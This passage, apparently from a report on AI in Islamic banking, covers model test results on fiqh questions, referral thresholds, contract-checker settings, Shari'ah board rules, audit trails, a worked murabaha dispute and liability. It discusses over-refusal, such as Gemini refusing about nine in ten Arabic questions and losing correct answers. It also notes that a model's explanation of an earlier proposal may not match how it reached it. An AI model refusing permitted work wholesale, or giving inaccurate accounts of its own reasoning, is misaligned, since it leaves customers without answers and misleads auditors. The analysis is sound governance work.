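| GPT-4o | English | Basic | 0% | 45% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | English | Basic | 20% | 40% | About half |
| Fanar 9B | English | Basic | 25% | 48% | 64% |
| Fanar 9B | English | Strict | 4% | 54% | 56% |

The error rates are higher than in the full test, presumably because this grading had no category for partly right answers. Some figures are only approximate. Gemini's English results, including 45% correct answers, add up to 105%.

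Elmahjub and colleagues cite the first row, in which Gemini refused 90% of the Arabic questions and got 1% wrong. But with the same prompt, Gemini refused only 20% of the English questions and got 40% wrong. It also answered only about five of the Arabic questions, too few to show that its answers are reliable when it gives them.

In English, the sterner warning made Fanar refuse fewer questions, about two instead of 12. A bank therefore can't assume that a more forceful prompt will make a model more careful. It has to test the exact wording it plans to use, in every language its customers write in.

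### Wrong answers and needless refusals

In the full test, Gemini answered 26% of the Arabic questions fully right and 23% wrong. If the smaller sample was typical, the prompt removed about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, but it also removed at least 17 good ones, leaving only 9 correct answers. With the prompt, Gemini refused about nine in ten questions, which would leave most of them to scholars.

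A bank can decide how cautious the system should be by comparing the costs. It should refer a case if

probability of error × cost of an error > cost of a referral

Suppose a scholar's time costs $20 per question. If a wrong answer about a late fee costs $400 to correct, the system should refer the question whenever the chance of error is above 5%. If a wrong answer could void the car murabaha and lose the bank its $3,000 profit, the limit falls to about 0.7%. But a customer who has taken riba because of the bank's advice may not accept that a refund settles the matter, so the board may want a stricter limit than one based on financial costs alone.

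The formula needs a reliable estimate of the chance of error. Answers that a model gives with 95% confidence should be right about 95% of the time. The bank can check this on questions its scholars have already answered, and should do so separately for each school because accuracy can differ between them. In English, GPT-4o got 56% of FiqhQA's Hanafi rulings fully right but only 37% of the Maliki ones.

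Some triggers for review don't depend on the model's confidence. Ordinary code can refer a question to scholars if the search finds no text in force, if the amount exceeds a limit, or if a contract contains a clause that isn't in the template. The bank can also put the question to the model twice in different words and refer it if the answers conflict. These methods catch some cases where the model is confident but wrong.

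Atif and colleagues point out that refusing to answer is not enough for questions about financial transactions, because the answer often depends on facts the customer left out. A good system would notice what is missing and ask for it. For the $50 late fee, it would ask who receives the money and why the customer missed the instalment. It could then answer an ordinary case and give the scholar a useful account of a difficult one.

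### Fatwa Chat

Islamweb, the website whose fatwas several of the tests used, has a service called Fatwa Chat that answers questions on WhatsApp and Telegram and refers novel and complex ones to human muftis. The service searches more than 400,000 fatwas and works with the Fanar platform. Qatar's Ministry of Endowments and Islamic Affairs presented it in July 2026 at a forum that IslamOnline (2026) helped organise and reported on.

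Jassim Al-Ali, a director at the ministry, put user satisfaction at 99%. The report omits how the ministry measured this and how many users took part. High satisfaction also would not prove the answers are accurate, since most people who ask a mufti can't check his answer.

It would be more useful to know how often the service refers questions and how often it fails to refer ones it should. A search for similar fatwas can easily miss what is new in a question. For example, a customer whose late fee goes to the bank's own foundation might get the usual answer about fees paid to charity. The ministry could measure how often this happens by changing the decisive fact in questions the service answers well and counting how many it then refers.

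A referral also has to give the mufti enough information about the person's situation. Alexandre Caeiro of Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Qatar observes that people turn to online muftis for more than a legal ruling, and that muftis are not always trained to meet their expectations. Someone who asks about a missed instalment may also be frightened of losing his home. If the software reduces his message to a one-line question, the mufti will answer only the legal point.

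### How much work reaches the scholars

Suppose a bank runs an AI checker over 10,000 contracts, of which 1% are faulty. The checker catches 90% of the faulty contracts and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Scholars now read 585 contracts instead of 10,000. At 20 minutes each, this takes 195 hours instead of more than 3,300. But only 90 of the 585, or 15%, contain a fault, because the 90% catch rate applies to just 100 faulty contracts and the 5% false-alarm rate applies to 9,900 sound ones.

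The bank can usually adjust how readily the checker raises a flag. The middle row of the next table repeats the example, and the other two rows use invented but plausible figures.

| Setting | Faults caught | False alarms | Contracts to read | Faults that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few flags | 70 | 99 | 169 | 30 |
| Middle | 90 | 495 | 585 | 10 |
| Many flags | 97 | 1,485 | 1,582 | 3 |

The middle setting catches 20 more faults than the setting with few flags but adds 416 contracts to read, or about 21 for each extra fault. The setting with many flags catches only seven more faults than the middle one and adds another 997 contracts, or about 142 for each extra fault. At 20 minutes a contract, a scholar would spend 47 hours finding each of those seven faults. That time might be better spent on the templates, where one correction can fix hundreds of contracts.

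The ten faults that pass at the middle setting are unlikely to be random, because the checker probably misses contracts whose wording looks lawful. If all ten come from the same new template, a scholar could have prevented them by reading that template before launch.

### What regulators require of boards

Bank Negara Malaysia's *Shariah Governance* (2019) requires an Islamic bank to have a Shariah committee, the Malaysian name for a Shari'ah board, with at least five members. Most of them, including the chairman, must be qualified in Shari'ah, which means at least a relevant bachelor's degree, a solid knowledge of the field and strong Arabic. The committee must meet at least every two months, and each member must attend at least 75% of the meetings and may not send a substitute. The bank must give the committee complete and timely information and pay for any outside experts the committee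 needs.

A committee that meets six times a year could not review all 585 flagged contracts itself. It would have about 98 to review at each meeting, which would take more than eight hours even at five minutes each. Bank Negara Malaysia allows staff with Shari'ah qualifications to give daily advice based on existing rulings, so they can deal with most flagged contracts and send the committee only those that raise a new question. If the committee cannot reach a decision, the bank must refer the matter to the central bank's Shariah Advisory Council.

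Under a Bank Negara Malaysia rule, the committee may delegate its responsibilities to other people or departments but remains fully accountable for the results. The rule predates ChatGPT and does not mention software, but the same principle would reasonably apply to a committee that let an AI model clear contracts on its behalf. The committee could not excuse a faulty contract by saying that the model had passed it.

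Requirements differ between countries. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *The Principles of Islamic Shari'a* (2010) calls for an independent board of at least three scholars that follows AAOIFI's governance standards. When a board has only three members, keeping routine cases away from it is even more important.

Specific rules for AI are less developed. Bank Negara Malaysia published a discussion paper on AI in finance in August 2025, but it is not binding, according to the law firm HHQ's *Bank Negara Malaysia's Discussion Paper*. The central bank's survey, reported in The Sun's *Financial service providers increasingly adopting AI*, found that 71% of banks and development finance institutions already had at least one AI application in 2024, up from 56% a year earlier. The figure covers both conventional and Islamic institutions, and many of these applications are unrelated to Shari'ah rulings.

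### Few scholars, many seats

Slow review is a long-standing complaint. In *The Potential Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Shariah Supervision in Islamic Banks*, Tohyala (2026) cites delays in the transactions that banks refer to their supervision committees as a reason to automate part of the work. One cause may be that the same scholars serve many institutions.

Abdullah, Shaharuddin and colleagues (2024), in *AI applications for fiqh rulings in Islamic Banks*, interviewed ten Malaysian committee members as a group and listed their positions. The ten held about 30 seats, an average of about three each, which may not be typical because the researchers did not choose them at random. One chaired the committees of three institutions, sat on a fourth and belonged to two national advisory councils. The central bank now limits a scholar to one licensed Islamic bank, one licensed insurer and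 one development institution, so he can still sit on three committees.

All ten believed that AI could help with work on the Shari'ah. They hoped it would find and sort rulings from AAOIFI, the central bank and other sources, leaving them more time for judgement. They worried about the quality of the data, how well a system would read Arabic texts, and answers without sources to check. Some also wanted a tool that could predict how a ruling would affect particular groups of people.

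The scholars agreed unanimously that AI is not expected to perform *ijtihad*, the independent reasoning by which a jurist derives a new ruling. One member thought that, among the tasks that come before a ruling, AI is most useful for understanding the sources, less useful for understanding the purposes of the law, and able to offer only clues about present circumstances and likely consequences. His ranking fits the hope that AI will improve library search better than it fits the performance of models that answer from memory, which often get the details of a text wrong.

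The ten scholars' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they spoke in front of one another, which makes dissent harder, and mostly discussed what an AI assistant might do for them. Abdullah and colleagues did not observe anyone using one to prepare a ruling, so the study shows that scholars are willing to try AI but not whether it improves their work.

Abdullah and colleagues suggest that Malaysia's Islamic banks jointly own a company that would build and run one assistant for the whole industry. This would save scarce scholars from checking a separate system at every bank. But any mistake in the shared assistant would affect every bank, so it would need a stricter review than an assistant used by a single bank.

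### What boards know about technology

A scholar who can judge a murabaha may not be able to judge a model's test results. In *Governance of FinTech Innovations in Islamic banking*, Meero (2026) cites studies in which boards had difficulty with AI-related products, and in which limited technical knowledge delayed approval. Other studies he cites found that boards often see a product only at the final stage. By then, changing it is expensive, and the board is under pressure to accept it.

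Meero then surveyed 80 experts in the six Gulf states, about 45% of whom sat on Shari'ah boards. Experts who rated board members' digital skills more highly also tended to rate the boards as more effective, but the correlation was only 0.21, which would account for about 4% of the differences in the effectiveness ratings. Meero reports this as a positive effect, although it narrowly missed the study's threshold for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06, against a limit of 0.05). Early involvement of the board made no detectable difference (r = −0.07).

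The survey measured opinions about effectiveness, many of them from board members rating boards like their own, so these results don't show that early review is useless or that technical knowledge hardly matters. To find out whether early review works, a researcher would have to compare how many faults boards find at different stages.

Some more favourable evidence comes from *Does digitalization affect shariah supervisory board efficiency?* (2024), which examined 79 Islamic banks from 2012 to 2021 and found that boards were more efficient where banks were more digital. But it measured efficiency by what banks disclosed about zakat and in their boards' reports, and a bank can publish a fuller report without its scholars understanding the software any better.

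One remedy is a joint panel of scholars and AI specialists. Zulkepli and colleagues recommend closer collaboration between scholars and the industry. The specialists could measure how often a model misses a condition of sale, and the scholars could decide which omissions make the sale void, since neither group could do both well. The panel would work best if it met before the bank chose a supplier, when it could still insist on access to test results and notice of changes to the model.

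Malaysian rules already allow AI specialists to sit on a Shari'ah committee, because a minority of its members may be experts in other fields, provided that they are Muslims. But the committee decides by simple majority, so if it has three scholars and two AI specialists, the specialists and one scholar can outvote the other two scholars on a question of fiqh. A bank can avoid this by having the specialists advise the committee without a vote.

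A regional Shari'ah council could also pool expertise and afford technical staff that a small bank cannot, but it might take longer to reach a decision. In Meero's survey, each additional point that respondents gave existing boards for effectiveness roughly halved the odds that they supported a regional council for the Gulf.

### Agreeing with the machine

Even a well-informed scholar may defer to the software. If a model gives him a fluent draft with a verdict and three citations, his task becomes finding a reason to disagree rather than forming his own view. The risk is greater when he is short of time, which is also when a bank is most likely to give him such a tool.

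The contract checker can cause the opposite error. Since 85% of its flags are false alarms, a scholar who dismissed every one without reading the contract would be right 85% of the time. If he became careless and overlooked one in five of the 90 real faults, another 18 faulty contracts would pass, bringing the total to 28, yet the bank's records would still show that a scholar had reviewed all 585 flagged contracts.

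A bank can measure both tendencies. It can mix contracts with known faults into those the scholar reviews and count how many he finds. It can also give him some drafts that contain a deliberate mistake, such as a murabaha answer that omits the bank's duty to take possession first. He should know that the bank does this, but not which cases are tests. Someone has to remove the planted contracts before they reach a customer. For important cases, the scholar can write down his own answer before he sees the model's. This takes longer, so it suits new products better than routine car contracts.

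### Who pays the scholars

A scholar who blocks a profitable system acts against the interests of the bank that pays him. Bank Negara Malaysia tries to limit this pressure. Neither a member of a bank's Shari'ah committee nor his immediate family may be a substantial shareholder of the bank or have had significant business with it in the previous two years. He may serve the same bank for no more than nine years. The bank's directors set the policy on his pay, but the bank cannot dismiss him without Bank Negara's written approval.

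The conflict remains under these rules because the bank still decides whom to nominate and whether to apply for a member's reappointment. A scholar who has delayed several products may expect not to be reappointed. Neither Meero nor Abdullah and colleagues measured whether pay or reappointment affects rulings, so the size of the problem is unclear.

AI gives the bank a less visible way to influence the review. Instead of arguing with a scholar, a manager who wants fewer delays could change the setting that determines which contracts the scholar sees. If a manager moved the checker in the example from the middle setting to few flags, scholars would have 416 fewer contracts to read, but 20 more faulty contracts would go through without review. The board should therefore choose the setting itself and receive regular figures on how many cases the checker flags.

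## Audit trails, Shari'ah audit and liability

An *audit trail* is a record from which a reviewer can reconstruct what a system did, what data and rules it used, and who approved it. Auditors need it to explain an error, and a scholar or a court needs it to decide who is responsible for the harm. For example, if a manager makes the contract checker less sensitive without telling the board, the board can find out only from a record of the old setting, the new one and who changed it.

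### What the record has to contain

A signed murabaha contract may state that the bank owned the car, but it does not show how the system established this. For each transaction, the bank should keep at least the following:

| Item | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The customer's messages and the ownership record | Did the system work from the right facts? |
| Versions | The model, prompt, rule set and settings in use that day | Would today's system do the same? |
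| Retrieved passages | AAOIFI's clause on possession, with its date | Did the search find the right rule? |
| Output | The exact answer or proposal | What did the customer or the payment system receive? |
| Checks | "Possession: failed, no delivery record" | Which rule allowed or stopped the step? |
| Human review | The reviewer's name, what he saw, his decision and his reasons | Did a qualified person really decide? |
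| Contract steps | The times of the promise, purchase, possession and sale | Did the steps happen in the right order? |

The bank has to store the model's output because it may not be able to reproduce it, especially if the supplier has withdrawn that version. With ordinary code, an auditor who has the inputs and the rule set can repeat the check.

The record should also include failed checks. A sale that passed on the third attempt deserves more attention than one that passed on the first, because someone may have changed the data between attempts. For the same reason, each entry should show both when the event happened and when someone entered it.

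An employee who can edit the record can also hide a mistake. To prevent this, a program can give each entry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint. Changing an entry then changes every later fingerprint. If the bank sends the latest fingerprint to its external auditor every evening, it can't change earlier entries unnoticed. But, as with a blockchain, this does not show whether an entry was true when it was recorded.

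### One disputed murabaha

Suppose Hamid bought a $20,000 car from his bank for $23,000. Two months later, he finds the dealer's delivery note in the glove compartment. The dealer released the car on a Thursday, but Hamid had signed the contract on the Wednesday. He complains that the bank sold him a car it did not yet possess. The bank's record, together with the note, shows these events:

| Time | Event | Evidence |
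|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:02 | Hamid promises to buy the car | Signed promise |
| Tuesday 11:15 | The bank buys the car from the dealer | Contract naming the bank as buyer |
| Wednesday 14:05 | The model proposes the sale, and the code refuses | Failed check: no possession record |
| Wednesday 14:40 | An employee enters "car received" | No document attached |
| Wednesday 14:43 | The model proposes the sale again, and the code refers it to a Shari'ah officer because of the earlier failure | All checks passed |
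| Wednesday 14:44 | The officer approves the sale | Reason: "possession confirmed"; case open for 20 seconds |
| Wednesday 15:10 | Hamid accepts, and the sale takes effect | Signed contract |
| Thursday 09:30 | The dealer releases the car | Delivery note |

The bank can possess a car without physically receiving it, so the delivery note is not conclusive. The auditor has to find out whether the dealer had put the car at the bank's disposal by Wednesday afternoon. The purchase contract allowed the dealer to keep the car until the bank's payment cleared on Thursday morning, so on Wednesday the bank could not have collected the car or sent it anywhere. Hamid is right, and the sale came too early.

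The record also shows that the code did what its programmers intended, but they had let it accept a possession entry without a document from the dealer. An employee made a false entry, and the officer approved it without looking for the evidence. The bank can add a check for the document and train or discipline the employee and the officer. If it had kept only the signed contract, it might have blamed "the AI" and changed the wrong thing.

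The record can't show why the employee wrote "car received", so the auditor has to ask him. The employee may have wanted to finish before the weekend, or the dealer may have told him by phone that the car was ready.

### The model's own explanation

The bank could also ask the model why it proposed the sale the second time. The model might reply that it had confirmed the bank possessed the car. But according to the log, separate code ran that check and the model never opened the ownership record.

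A model's explanation of an earlier proposal is new text written afterwards, so it may not describe how the model reached that proposal. Reasoning written before the answer is somewhat better evidence because it can influence the answer, but the model may still have reached the answer some other way. In the inheritance test, for example, ALLaM gave the widow an eighth, but its stated reason would have led to a quarter.

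A logged check is more reliable because its meaning is narrower. "Possession: passed" means that the code found a possession entry at 14:43, and an auditor can confirm this by running the same code on the same data. The entry was false, but the auditor knows exactly what the code tested and can then question the entry.

Explanations are still useful as leads. If the model's explanation for proposing the sale was that Hamid was in a hurry, the auditor could remove his request for a quick decision, run the case 50 times and see whether the proposals change. The bank should therefore keep the explanation, but file it with the model's other output and not with the checks.

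### Internal and external audit

A *Shari'ah audit* examines whether an institution followed the Shari'ah rules that apply to it. The institution's own staff carry out the internal audit, and an independent firm carries out the external one. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) treats daily monitoring as a separate task, and neither audit replaces it. Under CBUAE's *Article (11) Internal Shari'ah Audit Division* (2023), internal auditors follow an annual plan for collecting and assessing evidence of the company's transactions.

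*Sharīʿah Audit Guidelines in Islamic Financial Institutions*, by Iqbal, Muhammad and Shahzad, compares six sets of rules and finds that regulators organise the internal audit differently. Pakistan's central bank requires a separate Shari'ah audit unit with qualified staff. Malaysia's makes the head of internal audit responsible for the Shari'ah audit. Saudi Arabia's requires an audit of relatively important areas at least once a year. A yearly audit is too slow for software, so the coded checks have to catch what they can between audits. If a faulty update arrives the day after an audit, a bank that signs 10,000 contracts a year could repeat the fault in nearly all of them before the next audit.

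AAOIFI's main rules on this subject are in its Governance Standard 1, on the framework for Shari'ah governance. In December 2024, AAOIFI (2024) announced a revised version, along with four other standards on the composition, work and reporting of Shari'ah boards and on how the principles apply to subsidiaries. The framework includes an external Shari'ah audit, as a requirement or a preference.

A year later, AAOIFI (2025) exempted institutions from the external Shari'ah audit if they are already audited under its own auditing standards. On the same day, AAOIFI (2025) issued a new version of one of those standards, which guides the financial statement auditor in giving an opinion on Shari'ah compliance. An exempt bank therefore still receives an independent opinion, but that opinion can come from the firm that audits its accounts. A bank whose auditor works under other standards does not qualify,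 and the exemption does not cover the internal audit.

AAOIFI's reason for the exemption is that two firms were doing overlapping work at the bank's expense. That is a fair point if the accounting firm knows enough fiqh, which is uncertain. Iqbal and colleagues cite a 2021 study of Pakistani banks that concluded that external Shari'ah auditors lacked the knowledge to assess the banks' transactions. The exemption did not create this problem, but it removes a chance for a more specialised firm to notice what the accounting firm missed.

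Financial auditors are also used to looking for errors large enough to mislead a reader of the accounts. Hamid's $3,000 mark-up would never matter to the accounts of a bank with billions in assets, but his sale is still void. A bank that uses the exemption should make sure its auditor also looks for small breaches. If an AI system arranges the sales, the auditor also needs access to the logs and someone who can read them. AAOIFI's announcements of the exemption and the new auditing standards do not mention AI.

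### What a clean sample proves

Auditors rarely read every contract. Suppose they pick 300 of a bank's 10,000 murabaha contracts at random and find no breach. This doesn't prove that all 10,000 comply, though the bank may be tempted to report that they do.

If a share *p* of all contracts is faulty, the chance that *n* random contracts are all sound is about (1 − *p*)^*n*. Auditors can ask how large *p* could be before a clean sample becomes an unlikely piece of luck, with a chance of only 5%:

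(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

This value is the *95% upper bound*. For 300 contracts it is about 1%, so as many as 100 of the 10,000 could be faulty. If 100 were faulty, about one in 20 samples of that size would still contain no faulty contracts, by chance.

| Random sample with no breach | 95% upper bound | Faulty contracts possible in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | About 490 |
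| 300 | 1.0% | About 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 30 |

By the same formula, the auditors would have to read nearly 3,000 contracts to lower the upper bound to ten faulty ones. If they find one breach in 300 contracts, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, or 160 contracts.

The calculation assumes that the auditors recognise every fault they see. If they recognise only 80%, there could be up to about 125 faulty contracts after a clean sample of 300, instead of 100. The calculation also assumes that the sample is random. If the bank's staff choose the files, even 1,000 clean contracts may be no evidence that the rest are sound.

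Random samples often miss rare faults that share a cause. Suppose a new template produces ten faulty contracts. A random sample of 300 would miss all ten about three quarters of the time, but an auditor who read one contract from every template would see the fault. Auditors should therefore take some contracts from each template, each model version and each branch, and choose the rest at random.

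The auditors also don't need to sample records for anything code can test. A program can check all 10,000 records in minutes and list every sale entered before its possession entry. It would not have listed Hamid's sale, because the false possession entry came before it. But it could also list every possession entry without a dealer's document, and the auditors could then spend their time phoning the dealers.

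### After a breach

The bank should first stop the practice and look for other cases. Suppose a search for possession entries with no supporting document finds 40 more sales, and the dealers confirm that the bank sold all 40 cars too early. Counting Hamid's, the bank would have 41 void sales, with a combined profit of $123,000 if all had the same terms as his.

Next the bank has to correct the contracts. Since the sale to Hamid was void, the car still belongs to the bank, and the $2,000 he has paid did not reduce a valid debt. He and the bank could agree on a new sale now that the bank owns the car, or he could return it and get his money back. The Shari'ah board would have to decide the terms, including whether he owes anything for two months' use.

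Some contracts can no longer be corrected, for example because the customer has paid in full and sold the car to someone else. The usual remedy is for the bank to give its profit on the contract to charity. It should not count the money as income or benefit from the gift in any other way.

But if a program takes $500 from a customer who owes nothing, the bank has to return the money to him. It can't give it to charity instead, because the money has a known owner.

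The bank may also have to report the breach to its regulator. Malaysia's Islamic Financial Services Act of 2013 requires an institution that discovers it has breached Shari'ah to notify the central bank and its own Shari'ah committee immediately, stop the business concerned immediately, and submit a plan to correct the breach within 30 days. Telling the regulator is especially useful when the fault lies in purchased software, because other banks may be running the same version.

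### Who answers for the harm

Returning the money settles Hamid's complaint, but somebody has to bear the cost. *A Jurisprudential Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Islam* (Ashaari, Subri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 papers on AI presented at the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's 2025 session. Seven deal mainly with *daman*, the duty to make good a loss. All seven place this duty on people and institutions, since an AI system has no legal capacity. In several of the papers, the maker pays if the harm comes from a defect, and the user pays if it comes from negligence or misuse. The "user" here is whoever operates the system, such as a doctor or a bank, rather than the customer.

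Applied to an Islamic bank, this division gives roughly the following results:

| Cause of the loss | Who probably bears it |
|---|---|
| A developer's update disables the possession check | The developer, because the product is defective |
| The bank ignores a warning about the update | The bank, at least for losses after the warning |
| An employee makes a false entry | The bank, which may have a claim against him |
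| The customer hides that he owns the dealership | The customer |

Two of the papers compare the operator of an AI system with the rider of an animal. The rider is liable for damage the animal does under his control, even though the animal chose where to step. The comparison explains well why a bank can't blame the software when Hamid complains. It is less helpful for dividing liability between the bank and the developer, because a horse has no manufacturer who can change its behaviour overnight without the rider noticing, as a software supplier can with the bank's system.

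Fiqh also distinguishes between causing harm directly (*mubashara*) and indirectly (*tasabbub*). Broadly, a person who destroys another's property himself pays even if he was careful, while one who merely creates the conditions for the damage pays only if he was at fault. A paper in Ashaari and colleagues' review treats AI as a merely technical cause and places responsibility on people. Hamid may have to prove negligence if the bank counts as an indirect cause, but not if it counts as the direct actor. Proving it would be difficult because he has never seen the system.

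Ashaari and colleagues concede that autonomous systems make this distinction less clear. They suggest also considering who controlled the system, who could foresee the risk and who benefited. On all three counts, the bank is usually the right party for a customer to approach first, because it chose the system, could test it and would have earned the $3,000. The bank can then try to recover the money from the developer if their contract allows this.

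A bank that invests a client's money as his agent holds it on trust and is liable only for misconduct, negligence or breach of the client's terms, not for ordinary losses. Suppose a client gives his bank $10,000 to invest in companies whose debt is at most 30% of market value. The bank's AI model still uses the old limit of 33% and buys shares in a company at 32%, and the shares lose $1,000. The bank broke the client's terms and should make good the loss. If the company's debt had been 28% of market value, the client would bear the same loss himself. Using an AI model doesn't change who is liable, because the bank is the agent and the model is its tool.

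If the Shari'ah board saw the complete test results and still approved an unlawful template, its members are answerable for the mistaken ruling, both professionally and before God. If management withheld the results, management is at fault. CBUAE's *Article (9) Responsibility of the Islamic Financial Institution* (2024) gives the board of directors ultimate responsibility for meeting the requirements on external Shari'ah audit and governance, though the board may delegate some duties to its audit committee.

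To claim compensation, a customer must also have suffered a loss. *Liability for Harm Resulting from the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, an Islamic legal study, extends liability to manufacturers, programmers and operators, but only where there is proof of actual damage. If a chatbot wrongly tells Hamid that he owes a late fee and he doesn't pay it, the bank owes him a correction but probably no money. Some real harms are also hard to value in money. Ashaari and colleagues point to papers suggesting that money may not be enough to make up for lost privacy or a damaged reputation.

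According to the same legal study, nothing in fiqh prevents AI from being given a limited legal capacity or its own financial personality in future. A minority of the papers at the Academy's session also allowed for some form of recognition. One combined it with layered responsibility, in which a system's creators, owners and users still share responsibility for it. Without that shared responsibility, recognition could hurt customers. An AI system with its own legal personality but only $100 in its account could not repay Hamid $2,000, and the bank could claim that he had sued the wrong party. The law would have to require someone to fund the account.

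All these ways of dividing liability depend on what caused the loss, and usually only the bank has a record of that. A bank that keeps poor records could benefit from its own carelessness, since nobody could prove a defect or negligence. Regulators could prevent this by presuming the bank is at fault whenever it cannot produce the record.

### Resolution 258 and the Riyadh Charter

Despite all this discussion, the resolution that came out of the Academy's session has no rule on who pays. Resolution 258 of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy permits the development and use of AI on six conditions:

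1. Its purpose, use, funding and outcomes are lawful.
2. It brings benefit and prevents harm.
3. It does not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols.
4. It protects information and preserves public and private rights and freedoms.
5. It does not threaten the security of individuals, society or the nation.
6. Its use is honest, properly documented and transparent.

The sixth condition gives an Islamic bank a religious reason to keep an audit trail, but the Academy did not specify what the documentation should contain. The fourth condition limits who may see the documentation. Hamid's record might show that he lost his job, which the auditor may need to know but a salesman at the bank does not. Documentation also can't make up for failing the first condition, so a system that arranges loans at interest remains unlawful even if its logs are perfect.

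The Academy's resolution leaves legal personality for further study. As a collective opinion of scholars, it carries weight but does not bind a bank unless a regulator or the bank's own Shari'ah board adopts it. Malaysia's rules on tawarruq show how far practice can differ from the Academy's position.

The Academy reviewed the Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World, among other texts. ICESCO, an organisation of Muslim countries for education, science and culture, launched the charter in September 2024 with SDAIA, the Saudi data and AI authority. The charter and the Academy's decisions on AI are closely connected, since the head of ICESCO was rapporteur of the Academy's session on AI and chaired the committee that drafted the decisions, according to ICESCO (2025).

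The Charter seems to go further than the resolution on accountability. ICESCO's *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024), which describes the project, lists human control, accountability for the effects of AI, and ways to obtain redress and compensation for harm. It also separates principles for AI systems, people and institutions, and warns against confusing them. That separation helps with cases like Hamid's, because the software, the employee and the bank each need a different remedy. But the description does not specify how a bank and its developer should divide the cost, and it presents the Charter as focused on education, science and culture, not finance.

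All 53 ICESCO member states approved the Charter in March 2025, according to Arab News' *Islamic nations back Riyadh Charter for AI* (2025). This is a political commitment and does not by itself change a country's law. In December 2025, ICESCO and SDAIA signed an agreement to adopt and implement the Charter, which ICESCO (2025) presented as a step towards a common framework for its members. ICESCO has also launched an AI index for the Islamic world that, according to Leaders MENA, grew out of the Charter. A poor result on the index may embarrass a government, but it doesn't oblige a bank to pay. To get his $2,000 back, Hamid would have to rely on his contract, the bank's regulator or his country's courts.
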